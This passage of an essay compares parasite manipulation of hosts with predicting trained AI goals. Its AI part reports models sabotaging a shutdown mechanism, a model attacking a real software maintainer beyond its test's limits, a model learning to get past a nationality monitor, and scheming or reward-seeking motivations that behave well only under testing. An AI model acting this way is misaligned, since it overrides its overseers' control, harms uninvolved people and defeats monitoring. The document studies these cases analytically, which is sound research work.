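The team then dissected the mosquitoes and found that some that had fed on infected mice had no parasites. These uninfected mosquitoes had behaved like the infected ones, and the team detected no difference among 486 females in the long enclosure or 200 in the tube. In BioMed Central's *Unraveling how infection changes mosquito blood feeding* (2015), the researchers recall wondering how parasites could be changing behaviour without being present.

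A microscope can miss a light infection, and a sick mouse's blood may differ from a healthy mouse's in other ways. In another experiment, the team avoided both problems by feeding mosquitoes on healthy mice. They injected some of the mosquitoes with 200,000 heat-killed *E. coli* bacteria, which provoke the immune system but can't grow or secrete anything. The table shows how the mosquitoes' interest in a human hand changed between the first test, 6 to 8 days after the meal, and the second, 14 to 16 days after it.

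| Treatment | Change between the two tests |
|---|---|
| None | Fell |
| Chilling only | Fell |
| Chilling and an injection of sterile broth | No clear change |
| Chilling and an injection of killed bacteria | Rose (p = 0.037) |
| Blood from a mouse with malaria | Rose (p < 0.001) |

The effect of the killed bacteria fell somewhere between that of malaria and that of an injection of broth. It was statistically indistinguishable from both (p = 0.19 against malaria, p = 0.07 against broth), although malaria and broth clearly differed from each other (p = 0.003). Penn State's *mosquito behavior may be immune response not parasite manipulation* describes the effect of the bacteria as smaller than that of malaria. But the single dose of bacteria was arbitrary, and a different dose might have matched malaria more or less closely.

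These results count heavily against the idea that a live parasite has to keep secreting a drug into the mosquito's brain. They also undermine the idea that the mosquito starts biting more because the parasite is ready. Mosquitoes injected with dead bacteria, which cannot develop, became keener to bite on about the same schedule. The schedule may be the mosquito's own, and its match with the parasite's development could be luck. Selection could also have favoured parasites that mature by the time the mosquito gets hungry again. Keeping mosquitoes at different temperatures could test whether biting follows the parasite's development or the mosquito's own schedule, provided that cold delayed the parasite more.

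But the experiments don't rule out manipulation, as Cator and colleagues say. A parasite could have evolved to work through the mosquito's immune system, and killed bacteria might set off the same pathway. The experiments also don't show that the mosquito benefits. In *Fitness consequences of altered feeding behavior in immune-challenged mosquitoes*, Ohm, Teeple and Nelson (2016) treat it as a separate hypothesis that changing when it feeds helps the mosquito cope with its own immune response.

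Some later accounts are less careful. *Experiment in semi-natural conditions did not confirm the influence of malaria infection* (2022) says that the earlier work "demonstrated" that changes in host-seeking were a general consequence of the immune response. The review *Host Manipulation by Parasites* judges that the mosquito's genes probably control the change. It relies partly on *Immune response and insulin signalling alter mosquito feeding behaviour* (Cator, Pietri and colleagues, 2015), which linked the change to insulin signalling, part of the system that regulates how a mosquito uses its food. That link shows which of the mosquito's pathways is involved, but it can't show whether selection on the parasite favoured triggering that pathway.

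Other evidence on mosquitoes fits both explanations. The London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine's *Unlocking the manipulation of mosquitoes by malaria parasites* (2013) reports that mosquitoes infected with the most dangerous human malaria parasite were three times as attracted to human odour as uninfected ones. Cator took a similar result from a Dutch group as support for a general immune response, but a parasite that manipulated its mosquito's behaviour would produce the same result. *Avian malaria and the overlooked metabolic pathways underlying mosquito–Plasmodium interactions* (2025) found that infection changed the activity of many mosquito genes involved in smell, but describes the mechanism as largely unexplored. To separate the explanations, a study needs a group of parasite-free mosquitoes whose immune systems have been challenged.

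The choice of species also matters. The review *Differential attraction in mosquito–human interactions and implications for disease control* (2020) notes that some studies found no change in infected mosquitoes, and that most studies paired parasites with mosquitoes they don't meet in the wild. Cator's experiments used such a pair, the rodent parasite and the mosquito. A parasite that had evolved a precise way to manipulate its usual mosquito might fail to manipulate another species that way, and experimenters would then see only the general response.

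### Wasps with a piece of nylon inside

*Xenos vesparum* is an insect that lives inside paper wasps (*Polistes dominula*). Infected workers become sluggish, desert their nests and gather in groups, where the parasites mate. The infected wasps survive the winter and in spring join established colonies, where the parasite can infect the young. Each step helps the parasite, and an observer who knew its life cycle could have predicted much of the sequence.

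*Zombies without puppeteers* (Starks, 2026) describes an older experiment in which two students wanted to measure how much energy a wasp spends fighting a parasite. They implanted a sterile two-millimetre nylon thread in workers' abdomens, expecting the wasps to use more energy, but the wasps tended to use less. In a field enclosure with 13 nests, the team implanted a thread in one worker from each nest and handled another in the same way without implanting anything. Six of the 13 workers with threads deserted their nests, compared with one of the 13 controls.

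Starks warns that the archive is incomplete. It has the spreadsheet of desertion counts but not the file with the original test, so the reported p-value of 0.041 comes from an old presentation slide. A two-sided Fisher's exact test, which calculates how often chance would split seven desertions at least this unevenly, gives about 0.07. The raw energy measurements are missing too. In an archived figure, 34 wasps with threads reduced their carbon dioxide output relative to 16 controls (p = 0.005). Among 19 wasps, the strength of the immune reaction around the thread didn't predict the drop, but 19 is too few to rule out a link. Starks therefore offers the results as a source of hypotheses, not as proof.

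The thread also reproduced only the beginning of the sequence. Nobody reported that wasps with nylon in them gathered in groups, overwintered or joined other nests. Uninfected wasps do all these things, though the same wasp doesn't necessarily do them all. Some females that emerge early leave the nest, gather, overwinter and return as potential breeders, and some spring females take over or join nests that others have started. Starks cites work showing that gene activity in the brains of infected workers shifts towards that of future queens. So *Xenos* may not need to create a new behaviour if it can push a worker into a way of life that other females already follow.

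Starks proposes treating passive manipulation as the default explanation until evidence rules it out, and defines it as a host response that "coincidentally" benefits the parasite. "Coincidentally" adds a claim about evolutionary history to a claim about mechanism. An experiment with a piece of nylon can show that a wasp leaves its nest without a chemical signal from a parasite, but not that the benefit to *Xenos* is a coincidence, because selection might have favoured parasites that irritate the wasp in a way that makes it leave.

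The proposed tests mostly concern the mechanism:

- **Place.** Researchers could implant threads in different parts of the abdomen. If only the place where a female *Xenos* sticks out has an effect, something about that spot matters. The existing threads went into the underside of the wasp, whereas the parasite emerges from the upper side, which already hints that the exact spot may not be critical.
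- **Wound or object.** A puncture alone could be compared with a thread left in place, to see whether the wasp is reacting to the injury or to a lasting foreign body.
- **Chemistry.** Extracts of the parasite, applied without an implant, would show whether a chemical signal is enough.
- **Brain state.** Gene activity in infected wasps could be compared with that in wasps with threads, handled controls and healthy females that leave of their own accord.
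- **Number of parasites.** If the wasp is responding to injury, extra parasites should add little once the injury is bad enough. Active manipulation might instead grow with each parasite, though Starks admits that neither prediction is certain.

For comparison, biologists know the active ingredient in the famous case of the jewel wasp, which stings a cockroach in the brain. Its venom interferes with nerve cells that use the chemical octopamine. The cockroach no longer starts walking on its own, and the wasp leads it to a burrow. Herbison, Lagrue and Poulin (2018), in *The missing link in parasite manipulation of host behaviour*, compare this with nicotine. Knowing only that smokers have more dopamine in their brains gives a correlation, but knowing about nicotine makes it possible to trace how tobacco causes addiction. They say that most research on manipulation is still at the correlation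 stage, with a "narrative" linking the parasite to the changed host.

### Bumblebees that stay out and then dig

Conopid flies inject their eggs into bumblebees. The larva grows until it nearly fills the bee's abdomen, and it kills the bee after 10 to 12 days. Before that, infected workers do two unusual things, and the obvious explanations for them are opposites.

Christine Müller and Paul Schmid-Hempel found that more than 70 per cent of worker bees infected with a parasitic larva stayed out of the nest at night, where it is colder. Barnard's *The sensible host stays cool* reports that Müller and Schmid-Hempel then let bees choose between a chamber as warm as the nest and one as cold as the night outside. Uninfected bees spent about half their time in the cold chamber, and infected bees more than 80 per cent. Cold lengthens the bee's life by slowing the larva's growth, so the bee seems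 to be treating its own infection.

In 1994 Müller also found that most infected bumblebees dig into the soil before they die. National Geographic explains that the digging makes no difference to the bee but matters a great deal to the fly, which spends the winter as a pupa inside the dead body. A pupa above ground would face months of cold. The fly therefore appears to control the digging.

An observer who considered only the fly's goal would have predicted the digging, but would have had little reason to predict that the bee would go somewhere that slowed the fly's growth. An observer who considered only the bee's goal would have predicted the move but not the digging. If we wait to see what the bee does before deciding whether the fly or the bee is in control, we can easily explain either behaviour, but we haven't predicted it.

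Both stories could be true, since host and parasite can each influence the same animal, or both could be wrong. Roulston, Larsen and Slatosky (2025), in *Death and diminishment*, exposed 30 workers from one colony to the flies, kept another 30 away from them and tracked all the bees outdoors with radio tags. Infected and uninfected bees were both likely to stay out at night after their fourth day of foraging, but infected bees started sooner. Infection may therefore bring forward something that experienced foragers do anyway. The evidence is thin, because the team recovered only six bees that later died of an infection caught in the laboratory, but it makes staying out look less like a special remedy. The finding doesn't explain why infected bees preferred the cold chamber.

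A worker leaves descendants mainly by helping its colony, so living longer helps only if it keeps bringing home food. The same study found that infected bees foraged normally for the first half of the infection but made fewer trips from about the sixth or seventh day. If the cold only adds days at the end, when the bee contributes little, the colony gains less than the extra lifespan suggests. The colony gains more if the cold slows the whole infection, including the period when the bee still works normally. Testing this would require weighing what bees bring home with and without access to the cold.

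### Zombies and hijackers

Some biologists think dramatic language makes it harder to keep such alternatives in mind. Doherty (2020) argues in *When fiction becomes fact* that science-fiction metaphors became more common in writing about manipulation over the previous two decades, and that some of the fiction has come to be accepted as fact. Doherty searched Google for "parasite" together with "manipulation", "mind", "hijack" or "zombie", chose newspaper and magazine articles at random from the first five pages of results, and made a picture of the most frequent words in their headlines. For scientific papers, Doherty searched a database for particular terms, read through the results and grouped them by year.

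The headlines are examples of sensational coverage, but they don't measure how common it is, because they were found by searching for "zombie". The papers are better evidence of a trend, provided that the use of these words grew faster than the field did. Neither count measures whether the words misled anyone. Doherty says this is possible and connects it with the illusory truth effect, people's tendency to believe a statement more after hearing it repeatedly.

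Doherty's examples of exaggeration come from widely reported parasites, including hairworms and *Toxoplasma*. The popular accounts of these two get the broad behaviour right but are more specific than the evidence supports. Crickets with hairworms don't seem to detect water from far away, and mice with *Toxoplasma* become less wary of foxes as well as cats.

Scientists use this language too. In Scientific American's *You Know Those Parasites That Control Our Brains?*, a researcher who studied the lancet fluke calls the reputation of *Toxoplasma* slightly exaggerated. But according to the same article, researchers usually have to decide whether a parasite is "willfully controlling the host" by assessing the evolutionary value of the change. Evolutionary value is evidence about selection, but it provides little evidence of control and none of will. The American Society for Microbiology's *Toxoplasma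 Made Me Do It* (2026) presents the parasite as to blame in its title, but quotes a microbiologist who points out that risk-takers may be more likely to catch it.

The word "manipulation" can mislead. The bacterium *Wolbachia* lives inside insect cells and passes from mother to offspring. In many species, when a male with *Wolbachia* mates with a female without it, some or all of the embryos die. This puts uninfected females at a disadvantage, so biologists call *Wolbachia* a reproductive manipulator and often a parasite. Hoffmann and Cooper (2024), who have used such terms themselves, argue in *Describing endosymbiont–host interactions within the parasitism–mutualism continuum* that the terms encourage people to assume harm to the host without measuring it.

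A simple model shows why that assumption can be wrong. Let p be the fraction of insects with *Wolbachia*, h the fraction of embryos that die in an incompatible mating, and c the fraction of her offspring that carrying the bacterium costs a female. An uninfected female meets an infected male with probability p, so she loses a fraction p × h of her offspring on average. An infected female loses c. If every infected mother passes the bacterium to all her young, it spreads only when

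p × h > c

With h = 0.5 and c = 0.1, that requires p to be above 20 per cent. When *Wolbachia* first arrives, p is close to zero, so killing embryos gives it almost no advantage and any cost will tend to eliminate it. Barring luck, it can become common only if it helps its host in some other way, which makes c negative. Someone who reasoned that a manipulator must be bad for its host would have predicted a positive c. The effect on the host can also change quickly. One strain of *Wolbachia* in fruit flies went from reducing the number of eggs females laid to increasing it within a few decades.

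### Could selection have favoured a general response?

Defenders of the manipulation hypothesis have a good reply to the experiments with dead bacteria and nylon. A dead bacterium can provoke a host's immune response by accident, but selection could still favour parasites that provoke the same response at the right time, just as it could favour worms that make fish hungry.

The idea is also plausible because a parasite has to deal with its host's immune system to survive, and immune signals affect the brain in many animals. This is why sick animals rest and lose interest in food and company. A parasite that already alters those signals to protect itself may need only a small further change to alter behaviour. Starks suggests a similar path, in which a parasite first benefits by chance from a general response and later evolves ways to strengthen or prolong it.

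In later experiments, Cator and colleagues found that the effect on mosquitoes depends on the dose of the immune challenge and its timing relative to the blood meal. Selection could therefore have shaped the effect in malaria if parasites differ in either respect and pass the difference on. The somewhat stronger effect of live malaria would fit such a history, but it would fit a difference in dose alone equally well.

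If any mechanism is compatible with the goal, as this reply implies, defenders need evidence other than the mechanism. They could compare related parasites that gain nothing from the change in behaviour. If those parasites cause the same change just as strongly and at the same time, selection for the benefit probably played no part in it. Defenders could also breed from the parasites whose hosts change most, as Hafer-Hahmann did with tapeworms, and then measure whether those parasites reach more new hosts.

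Sometimes the goal predicts something that a general response to illness would not. A sick animal usually loses interest in mating. *Host Manipulation by Parasites* describes a virus that crickets pass on during sex, and infected males court females sooner than healthy males do. The sign of manipulation here is that the host doesn't look ill, so a biologist searching only for strange behaviour could easily overlook it.

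The argument about *Toxoplasma* has been similar. Carl Zimmer reports that when a group of Australian parasitologists questioned whether it manipulates rodents, the biologist Joanne Webster called their dismissal of the idea "a little too naïve and simplistic". The critics had cited Webster's own experiment on beetles to support their view. Both sides agreed that nobody should assume an adaptation without evidence, so they were disputing how much evidence there already was for one in *Toxoplasma*.

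### When the usual conditions change

The explanation doesn't matter for some purposes. Cator and colleagues estimate that a 20 per cent cut in feeding-related deaths among mosquitoes with immature parasites, about the size of the effect in their long enclosure, could increase the force of malaria infection by 60 per cent. A health agency can use that figure to estimate how fast malaria spreads in an ordinary season, whether the parasite, the immune system or both cause the change.

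The explanation starts to matter when someone intervenes. Suppose 100 mosquitoes drink infected blood, 40 become infected, and a new treatment then kills all the parasites in those 40. If live parasites cause the later increase in biting, the treatment should return the mosquitoes to normal. If the immune response causes it, all 100 mosquitoes will bite more, including the 60 that never became infected, and the treatment won't change that. The treatment will still prevent malaria, but people will be bitten just as often and remain exposed to anything else the mosquitoes carry. The second forecast seems safer, because the mosquitoes that had cleared their parasites early still changed their behaviour.

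If the immune explanation is right, a method of mosquito control that provokes the insects' immune systems without killing them might also make them more eager to bite a week or two later. We would not predict this risk from the parasite's goal. Whether this happened would depend on the dose and on how recently the mosquitoes had fed, so the method would need testing before wide use.

The effect of removing the parasite from an infected wasp would depend on why she stopped working. If *Xenos* has to keep sending a signal, a worker that loses her parasite early enough should go back to work. If a wound is enough to make her live like a future queen, removing the parasite may come too late, and the operation could itself be the kind of injury that makes her leave. Similarly, a beekeeper might shut a bumblebee colony in at night to protect the workers from cold and predators. If infected bees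 stay out to slow the growth of the parasite larvae inside them, shutting them in would keep the larvae warm and kill the bees sooner.

Neither "the bee wants to slow the fly" nor "the fly wants to be buried" identifies the cue that sets off the bee's behaviour, so neither is enough to predict what an infected bee will do in a warmer or more built-up place. On unusually warm nights, a bee that stays out by habit would run the risks of sleeping in the open without slowing the larva much, while a bee that seeks out cold would presumably move to the coolest place it could find. Where the ground is too hard to dig, the bee would lose nothing, but the fly would probably die in the winter.

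## Do attributed goals predict what trained AI systems do?

Developers train many AI systems by reinforcement learning. The system attempts a task, a scoring procedure assigns a reward, and an algorithm adjusts the system to make highly rewarded behavior more likely. Reward shapes the system roughly as reproductive success shapes a fluke, and observers reason from both in the same way. For an AI system, they look at what earned reward, assume the system wants that, and predict how it will behave in new situations.

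Someone predicting an AI system's behavior starts with an advantage over a biologist, who has to reconstruct what helped flukes in the past. The system's developers chose the scoring rule used in training and can look it up. But several goals can fit the same training, and they lead to different predictions once conditions change.

### The agent that ran past the coin

Langosco, Koch and colleagues gave an early example in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022). They trained agents on a simple video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. The agents earned a reward for reaching the coin, which was always at the end of the level during training. When the researchers moved the coin elsewhere, the agents still got past the obstacles skilfully but often ran past the coin to the end of the level.

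An observer who thought the agent wanted the coin would have predicted its behaviour perfectly in training but wrongly once the coin was moved. More training of the same kind would not have shown which goal was right, because "get the coin" and "get to the end" required the same moves in every training level. When the researchers included a small proportion of levels with the coin elsewhere, which could distinguish the two goals, the agents became much more likely to go for the coin.

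The mantids that walk onto asphalt are a close parallel. They move toward polarised light rather than permanent water, much as the agent moves toward the end of the level rather than the coin.

An attributed goal can also be wrong in other ways. AI 2027's *AI Goals Forecast*, part of a scenario about future AI, lists several goals that training might give an imagined system. The goal might be the high score itself, or something that went along with high scores in training, such as knowledge, power or resources, which are useful for almost any purpose. Ordinary tests may not show which of these goals a system has. *From personas to intentions* argues that most methods for describing a chatbot's character record how it behaves in familiar conditions and don't look for evidence that could decide between rival motives.

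### Which goals would training favour?

In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, published in December 2025, Mallen and Shlegeris propose a way to predict which goals a given kind of training should favour. They describe training as selecting among "cognitive patterns", which are computations inside the AI that influence its actions. A pattern has more influence if removing it would change the AI's actions more, and across more situations. Training selects a pattern when it increases the pattern's influence.

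Mallen and Shlegeris use "motivation" to mean a pattern that favours whatever actions it predicts will lead to some outcome X. They use the word only to predict behaviour and don't claim that the AI contains a part resembling a motive, so motivations in this sense are attributed goals.

To use the model, a forecaster works out what a candidate motivation would make the AI do in training. The forecaster then traces the effects of those actions through a causal diagram to see how much influence they would give the motivation in deployment, when people use the AI for real work. In the main example, a coding agent earns reward for passing tests and for a good score from another AI model that judges its work. A motivation to pass tests does well because passing tests leads to reward, and reward increases the influence of whatever produced it.

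Whether training favours a motivation sometimes depends on what the AI is able to do. Suppose an AI is motivated to raise the reward figure stored in a log file. Training will favour this motivation if the AI's best way to raise the figure is to pass the tests, but not if it can edit the file without changing the reward that training uses.

Finally, the forecaster considers that some motivations are more likely than others to arise in the first place. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI starts with two patterns, one that aims to write correct code and one that aims to pass the tests, and that the code-writing pattern has 100 times as much influence. The tests are wrong in 5 per cent of tasks, so the code-writing pattern gets an average reward of 0.95 and the test-passing pattern gets 1. If each round of training multiplies a pattern's influence by its average reward, the test-passing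 pattern's influence grows relative to the other's by a factor of 1/0.95, or about 1.053, per round. After 40 rounds, the code-writing pattern still has about 13 times as much influence, and the two become equal after about 90 rounds.

So an AI may not end up with the motivation that training most favours. Mallen and Shlegeris add that many current models probably never learn some ways of cheating that would have earned more reward, because they never tried them in training. Dennett made the same point about natural selection, which can favour a suitable variant only if one arises.

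In the model, three kinds of motivation would do as well as possible in training. "Fitness-seekers" want influence in deployment, or something that directly causes it, such as reward. "Schemers" want influence because it would help them reach some long-term goal. "Kludges" are collections of narrow aims that each happened to earn reward in some part of training. Of the three, kludges are the most like the hairworm's attraction to polarised light.

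These motivations can all produce the same behaviour in training. The table shows where forecasts based on them differ, and lists reward-seekers and influence-seekers as two kinds of fitness-seeker. In the open test, developers credibly offer the AI a high reward for doing something harmful.

| Motivation | In the open test | In deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeker | Takes the reward | Probably acts as if it might still be in training |
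| Influence-seeker | Refuses, to avoid retraining | Keeps its behaviour looking desirable |
| Schemer | Probably refuses, for the same reason | Tries to gain lasting power |
| Kludge | Depends on its aims | Depends on its aims, but may resemble training |

The open test can expose a reward-seeker if it accepts the offer. An AI that wants to behave well would refuse, but so might an influence-seeker or a schemer. If developers discard every AI that accepts, they may therefore keep some influence-seekers and schemers along with the well-behaved AIs.

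The model gives little indication of which motivation is most likely overall. Mallen and Shlegeris give reasons on both sides. There are far more possible long-term goals than ways of wanting reward, which favours schemers. But a schemer has to reason from a distant goal to each action, and training may favour quicker methods. Nobody has quantified these considerations, so the model mainly predicts what an AI will do if it has a particular motivation.

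An observer may also choose a goal to fit what a thing has already done, which is Dennett's lectern problem. Mallen and Shlegeris acknowledge in a footnote that their definition can describe any behaviour, since one can always say that an AI in a given situation is motivated to do exactly what it does there. They consider this useful because it lets them describe goals and reflexes in the same terms. But a forecaster who describes an AI as a kludge with enough aims can never be wrong, unless someone lists the aims beforehand.

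*Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a follow-up from May 2026, says that the original left out the AI's own reflection, which may be the main influence on its motives. It also predicts that culture will matter more as AI systems gain memory and communicate with each other, much as culture explains many human motives that selection on our ancestors doesn't. If so, the scoring rule will be less useful for predicting future systems than present ones.

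### A drive to survive or unclear instructions?

A well-known dispute about AI goals concerns shutdown. Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, gave models maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. Some models, most notably OpenAI's o3, sabotaged the shutdown mechanism. An observer might conclude that these models wanted to survive.

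Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025) tested another explanation, that the models were trying to finish the maths and didn't know which instruction took priority. The team ran 1,000 trials of each version of a similar set-up on Gemini 2.5 Pro. They counted the model as complying only if its next action was to ask for the next problem, which would shut it down. Even looking around first counted as a failure, whereas Palisade had counted only successful sabotage.

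| Version | Complied |
|---|---|
| No advance mention of shutdown | 7% |
| Told in advance to allow a shutdown | 84% |
| Told that allowing shutdown takes priority over everything else | 100% |
| Same, but told that it will be wiped and replaced by a newer model | 100% |
| Asked to shut down only after finishing the maths | 100% |

The 7 per cent figure is less worrying than it looks, because nobody had told the model in that version to allow a shutdown, and some of its other actions were attempts to submit its answers early or save its work.

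The last row is the best test. While the maths is unfinished, "wants to survive" and "wants to finish" both predict resistance. Once it is finished, of the two goals, only survival would still give a model a reason to resist. The complete compliance therefore counts against survival as the goal. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time when the order of priority was clear or the maths was already done, in 500 trials of each version.

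With no failures in 1,000 trials, the true failure rate in that exact situation is probably below 0.3 per cent, but it could be higher with other wording. Palisade still found some resistance with its own clarified instructions, and Google DeepMind confirmed that Palisade's wording worked less well than its own. The team concluded that the results do not rule out a mild preference for survival, but that this set-up is too sensitive to wording to measure one.

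Gemini may also not have taken the threat seriously. In a third of the trials in which it had no advance warning and failed to comply, its written reasoning included speculation about whether the shutdown message was part of the puzzle. Among the failures after an advance warning, the figure was 89 per cent.

A commenter on the post objected that unclear instructions were the wrong explanation. The commenter argued that staying switched on helps with almost any task, so a capable system has a reason to avoid shutdown whatever its goal is. On this view, Gemini followed that reasoning but gave more weight to an explicit instruction. One of the researchers replied that a model could resist shutdown just to finish its current task, without any general tendency to preserve itself, and that this was enough to explain the results.

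Both sides could accept every result in the table, but they disagree about what happens when nobody has thought to write the clarifying instruction. The commenter expects that many unwanted actions, including resisting shutdown, help with long tasks, and that there are too many to rule out one by one. To test that, researchers would have to give models long tasks with a variety of useful shortcuts that the instructions don't mention, and see whether the models take more of them as the tasks get longer.

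"Wants to survive" also fails to predict some newer results. Fortune (2026) describes University of California research in which models acted to preserve other models. The researchers suggested that the models might be imitating how people protect each other, avoiding harm to other agents in general, or showing something like solidarity among AIs. All three explanations fit the behaviour, as did those that biologists proposed after seeing bold hyenas. The three would predict different behaviour if the thing facing deletion were a person's pet or an ordinary program.

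### Telling a model that its target is real

In the shutdown experiments, researchers changed an instruction. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI systems, later tried changing what a model knew about the facts. In July 2026, it was testing whether Anthropic's Mythos 5 could solve a cybersecurity puzzle on a simulated network. The model also had internet access and tried to get malicious code into a real software project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the test. According to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), no real-world harm resulted. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model acted outside the intended limits in 9 of 43 runs.

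Mythos 5 had described the people involved as simulated characters. An observer could therefore suppose that it wanted to solve the puzzle without hurting anyone and was mistaken about whether the people were real. If so, correcting the mistake should stop the attack.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* by replaying the incident in a simulation without internet access. On long tasks, a model works from a summary of what it has done so far. Just before the attack, the team added up to 16 pieces of information to that summary indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the test. In some runs they then let the model continue, and in others they stopped it and asked about the maintainer.

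With about four edits, the model answered more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the limits of the test. But even with all 16 edits, it continued the attack in every sample. When the team also added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in only 3 of 25 samples.

| Supposed goal | Told the target is real | Also told not to attack |
|---|---|---|
| Solve the puzzle without harming real people | Stops | Stops |
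| Solve the puzzle whatever the harm | Continues | Continues |
| What happened | Continued every time | Continued in 3 of 25 |

Neither goal predicts both results. "Solve the puzzle by any method that nobody has ruled out" comes closer, but an observer would have to choose it after seeing the data, and it doesn't explain the three attacks. With 25 samples, the true attack rate could be from about 3 to 31 per cent. The team also put the prohibition in the summary, whereas a user would normally put it in the instructions, so the test doesn't show how well an ordinary prohibition would work.

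Still, the results suggest that stating a limit explicitly affected this model's behaviour much more than giving it a fact from which it could have inferred the limit. That would fit the shutdown experiments, in which an explicit order of priority removed the problem.

Järviniemi and colleagues also propose "motivated reasoning" as an explanation. When they asked Mythos 5 whether the maintainer was real, its answers often relied on bad arguments. For example, it concluded that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for AI coding assistants, though many human programmers use such assistants. The team listed 15 types of clearly invalid argument, all supporting the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Mythos 5 used them more than any other model tested, including less capable ones.

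Mythos 5 said "simulated" more often the further it had got with the task, without any new evidence for it. This makes motivated reasoning a more plausible cause of its one-sided errors. Security puzzles usually are simulated, so a model that expected this from the start would also tend to err towards "simulated", but a fixed expectation would not explain the increase. The team thinks the motive was probably to complete the task, but says this is hard to establish without information about how Anthropic trained the model.

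Other models besides Mythos 5 also showed a gap between answers and actions. Six of the seven models in this part of the study often attacked in situations where, if asked, they said an attack would do real harm. The result depends somewhat on the question, as three models showed a clear gap when the team asked only whether the maintainer was real.

The team also built 100 new simulated scenarios, each with a permitted target and opportunities to attack someone else. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to a forbidden target in 60 per cent of samples and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32 per cent. The other six models did so in 8 per cent or fewer, and two never did. So someone who generalised from the July incident would have correctly predicted what Mythos 5 did, but not what most of the other models did.

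Newer Anthropic models did much better than Mythos 5, but they were also much more likely to suspect that their conduct was being tested. Mythos 5 raised that suspicion in its reasoning in only 2 per cent of samples. Better values and better detection of tests would both produce good test results, but they lead to opposite predictions about conduct in real work. Biologists rarely have this problem, because animals such as snails don't behave better when they are in an experiment as a result of recognising it.

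### Measuring how well a goal fits

Some researchers have tried to measure goal-directedness rather than judge it. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) describes a definition by MacDermott and colleagues, under which a system is directed towards a goal to the extent that one can predict its choices by assuming it is pursuing that goal. The usual example is a mouse in a maze with some cheese.

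A simple version of the calculation shows how this works. Suppose the mouse faces a series of junctions, each with two paths, and takes the path towards the cheese a fraction q of the time, where q is at least one half. The observer assumes that it wants the cheese but makes mistakes, and chooses the error rate that fits best. The improvement over guessing at random, in bits per junction, is

1 + q × log₂(q) + (1 − q) × log₂(1 − q)

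A mouse that always turns towards the cheese scores 1, one that does so 90 per cent of the time scores about 0.53, and one that wanders at random scores 0.

This comes close to defining how useful an attributed goal is, and it makes no claim about what happens inside the mouse. But the coin example is a problem here too. A game-playing agent that makes perfect moves in training gets the top score for both "wants the coin" and "wants the end of the level". A high score shows only that a goal predicts well in the conditions the observer has sampled.

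Rajcic and Søgaard argue that goal-directedness can't be an objective measure. One reason is that the same behavior can fit both narrow and broad descriptions of a goal. The mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to its hunger, and it might or might not go after cheese in a different maze. Another reason is that when a system can't affect whether a goal is reached, every behavior serves that goal equally well. If the cheese were replaced with a black hole that pulled the mouse in whichever way it turned, wandering at random would be as good a way to reach it as any other. MacDermott and colleagues give such goals a score of zero, but what counts as affecting a goal depends on how the observer has set up the model.

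A third reason is that the method treats the system as a single agent in an environment that doesn't respond to it. If two mice compete for the cheese and watch each other, each one's best move depends on the other's, and the calculation quickly becomes unmanageable. The same problem arises with AI systems that work in teams and with two worms in one copepod.

These objections weaken the claim that a system really has a particular goal more than they weaken the use of goals for prediction. A forecaster needs to know whether the mouse will go after cheese in another maze, not the one true description of what it wants. But a score from this maze isn't enough to show whether it will.

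An AI may fail at a task because it lacks the ability or because it doesn't fully use the abilities it has. To tell which, Everitt and colleagues estimate a model's abilities on small parts of a task, calculate how well it should do on the whole task, and compare that with its actual performance. As a simplified example, suppose a task has two independent steps, and a model succeeds at one 90 per cent of the time and at the other 80 per cent. If it fully used these abilities, it would complete the whole task 72 per cent of the time. If it completes the task only 54 per cent of the time, it is using three-quarters of its ability.

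Everitt and colleagues applied their measure in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) and found that most models fell short of full goal-directedness. The scores were fairly consistent across tasks and differed from task performance. An observer who assumed that such a model would fully pursue the goal in its instructions would therefore have overestimated it. The researchers assigned the goals in this experiment, so the results provide little evidence about goals that a model might have picked up in training.

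### Apes, dogs and stick insects

*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), by Summerfield and colleagues, argues that research on "scheming" AI risks repeating the mistakes of 1970s research on ape language. Several research groups had taught chimpanzees and other apes to sign and reported what looked like sentences, but later analysis suggested that many of the signs were imitations of the trainers or attempts to get food. The paper says that research on AI scheming relies too much on striking anecdotes, too readily attributes human traits, and often lacks a clear hypothesis or a control condition.

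Poulin made much the same complaint about parasitologists in 1995, and the remedy is the same. The objection applies less to the shutdown experiments, which had control conditions and a rival explanation, and to the replay of the July incident, which varied the suspected cause directly. It applies more to the original reports of such behaviour, which usually show that a model did something alarming without showing what would have made it stop.

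Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, show how hard it can be to choose between a goal and a reflex. They borrow a scale from research on animals. A stick insect deceives predators by its shape and can't do otherwise. An opossum that plays dead responds to a threat by instinct. A dog may whine at the door as if it needed to go out, then play in the garden. It may intend to mislead its owner, or it may only have learned that whining opens the door. A poker player bluffs to influence what someone else believes.

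If the dog keeps whining in the same way when its owner acts sceptical, it has probably learned a habit, but if it changes tactics, it may be responding to what the owner believes.

In one experiment that Smith and colleagues discuss, training rewarded an AI model for favouring loan applicants of certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised it for mentioning nationality in its summaries. The model learned to describe the other applicants more critically, which got past the monitor. It might have planned to deceive the monitor, or acquired a habit of writing harshly about some people. Smith and colleagues suspect a habit, because the training was so narrow.

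The two accounts predict the same behavior as long as nothing changes. If the developers removed the monitor and told the model, a planner could start mentioning nationality openly, while a model with a habit would keep writing as before.

Some of the ambiguities have no obvious counterpart in parasites. Researchers often get a model to deceive by giving it a fictional scenario, which makes it unclear whether the model intends to deceive anyone or is playing a part. A scenario may also change what the model takes to be true, so that an apparent lie is an honest mistake. Smith and colleagues therefore conclude that researchers don't yet have enough clear examples of strategic deception to test whether a deception detector works.

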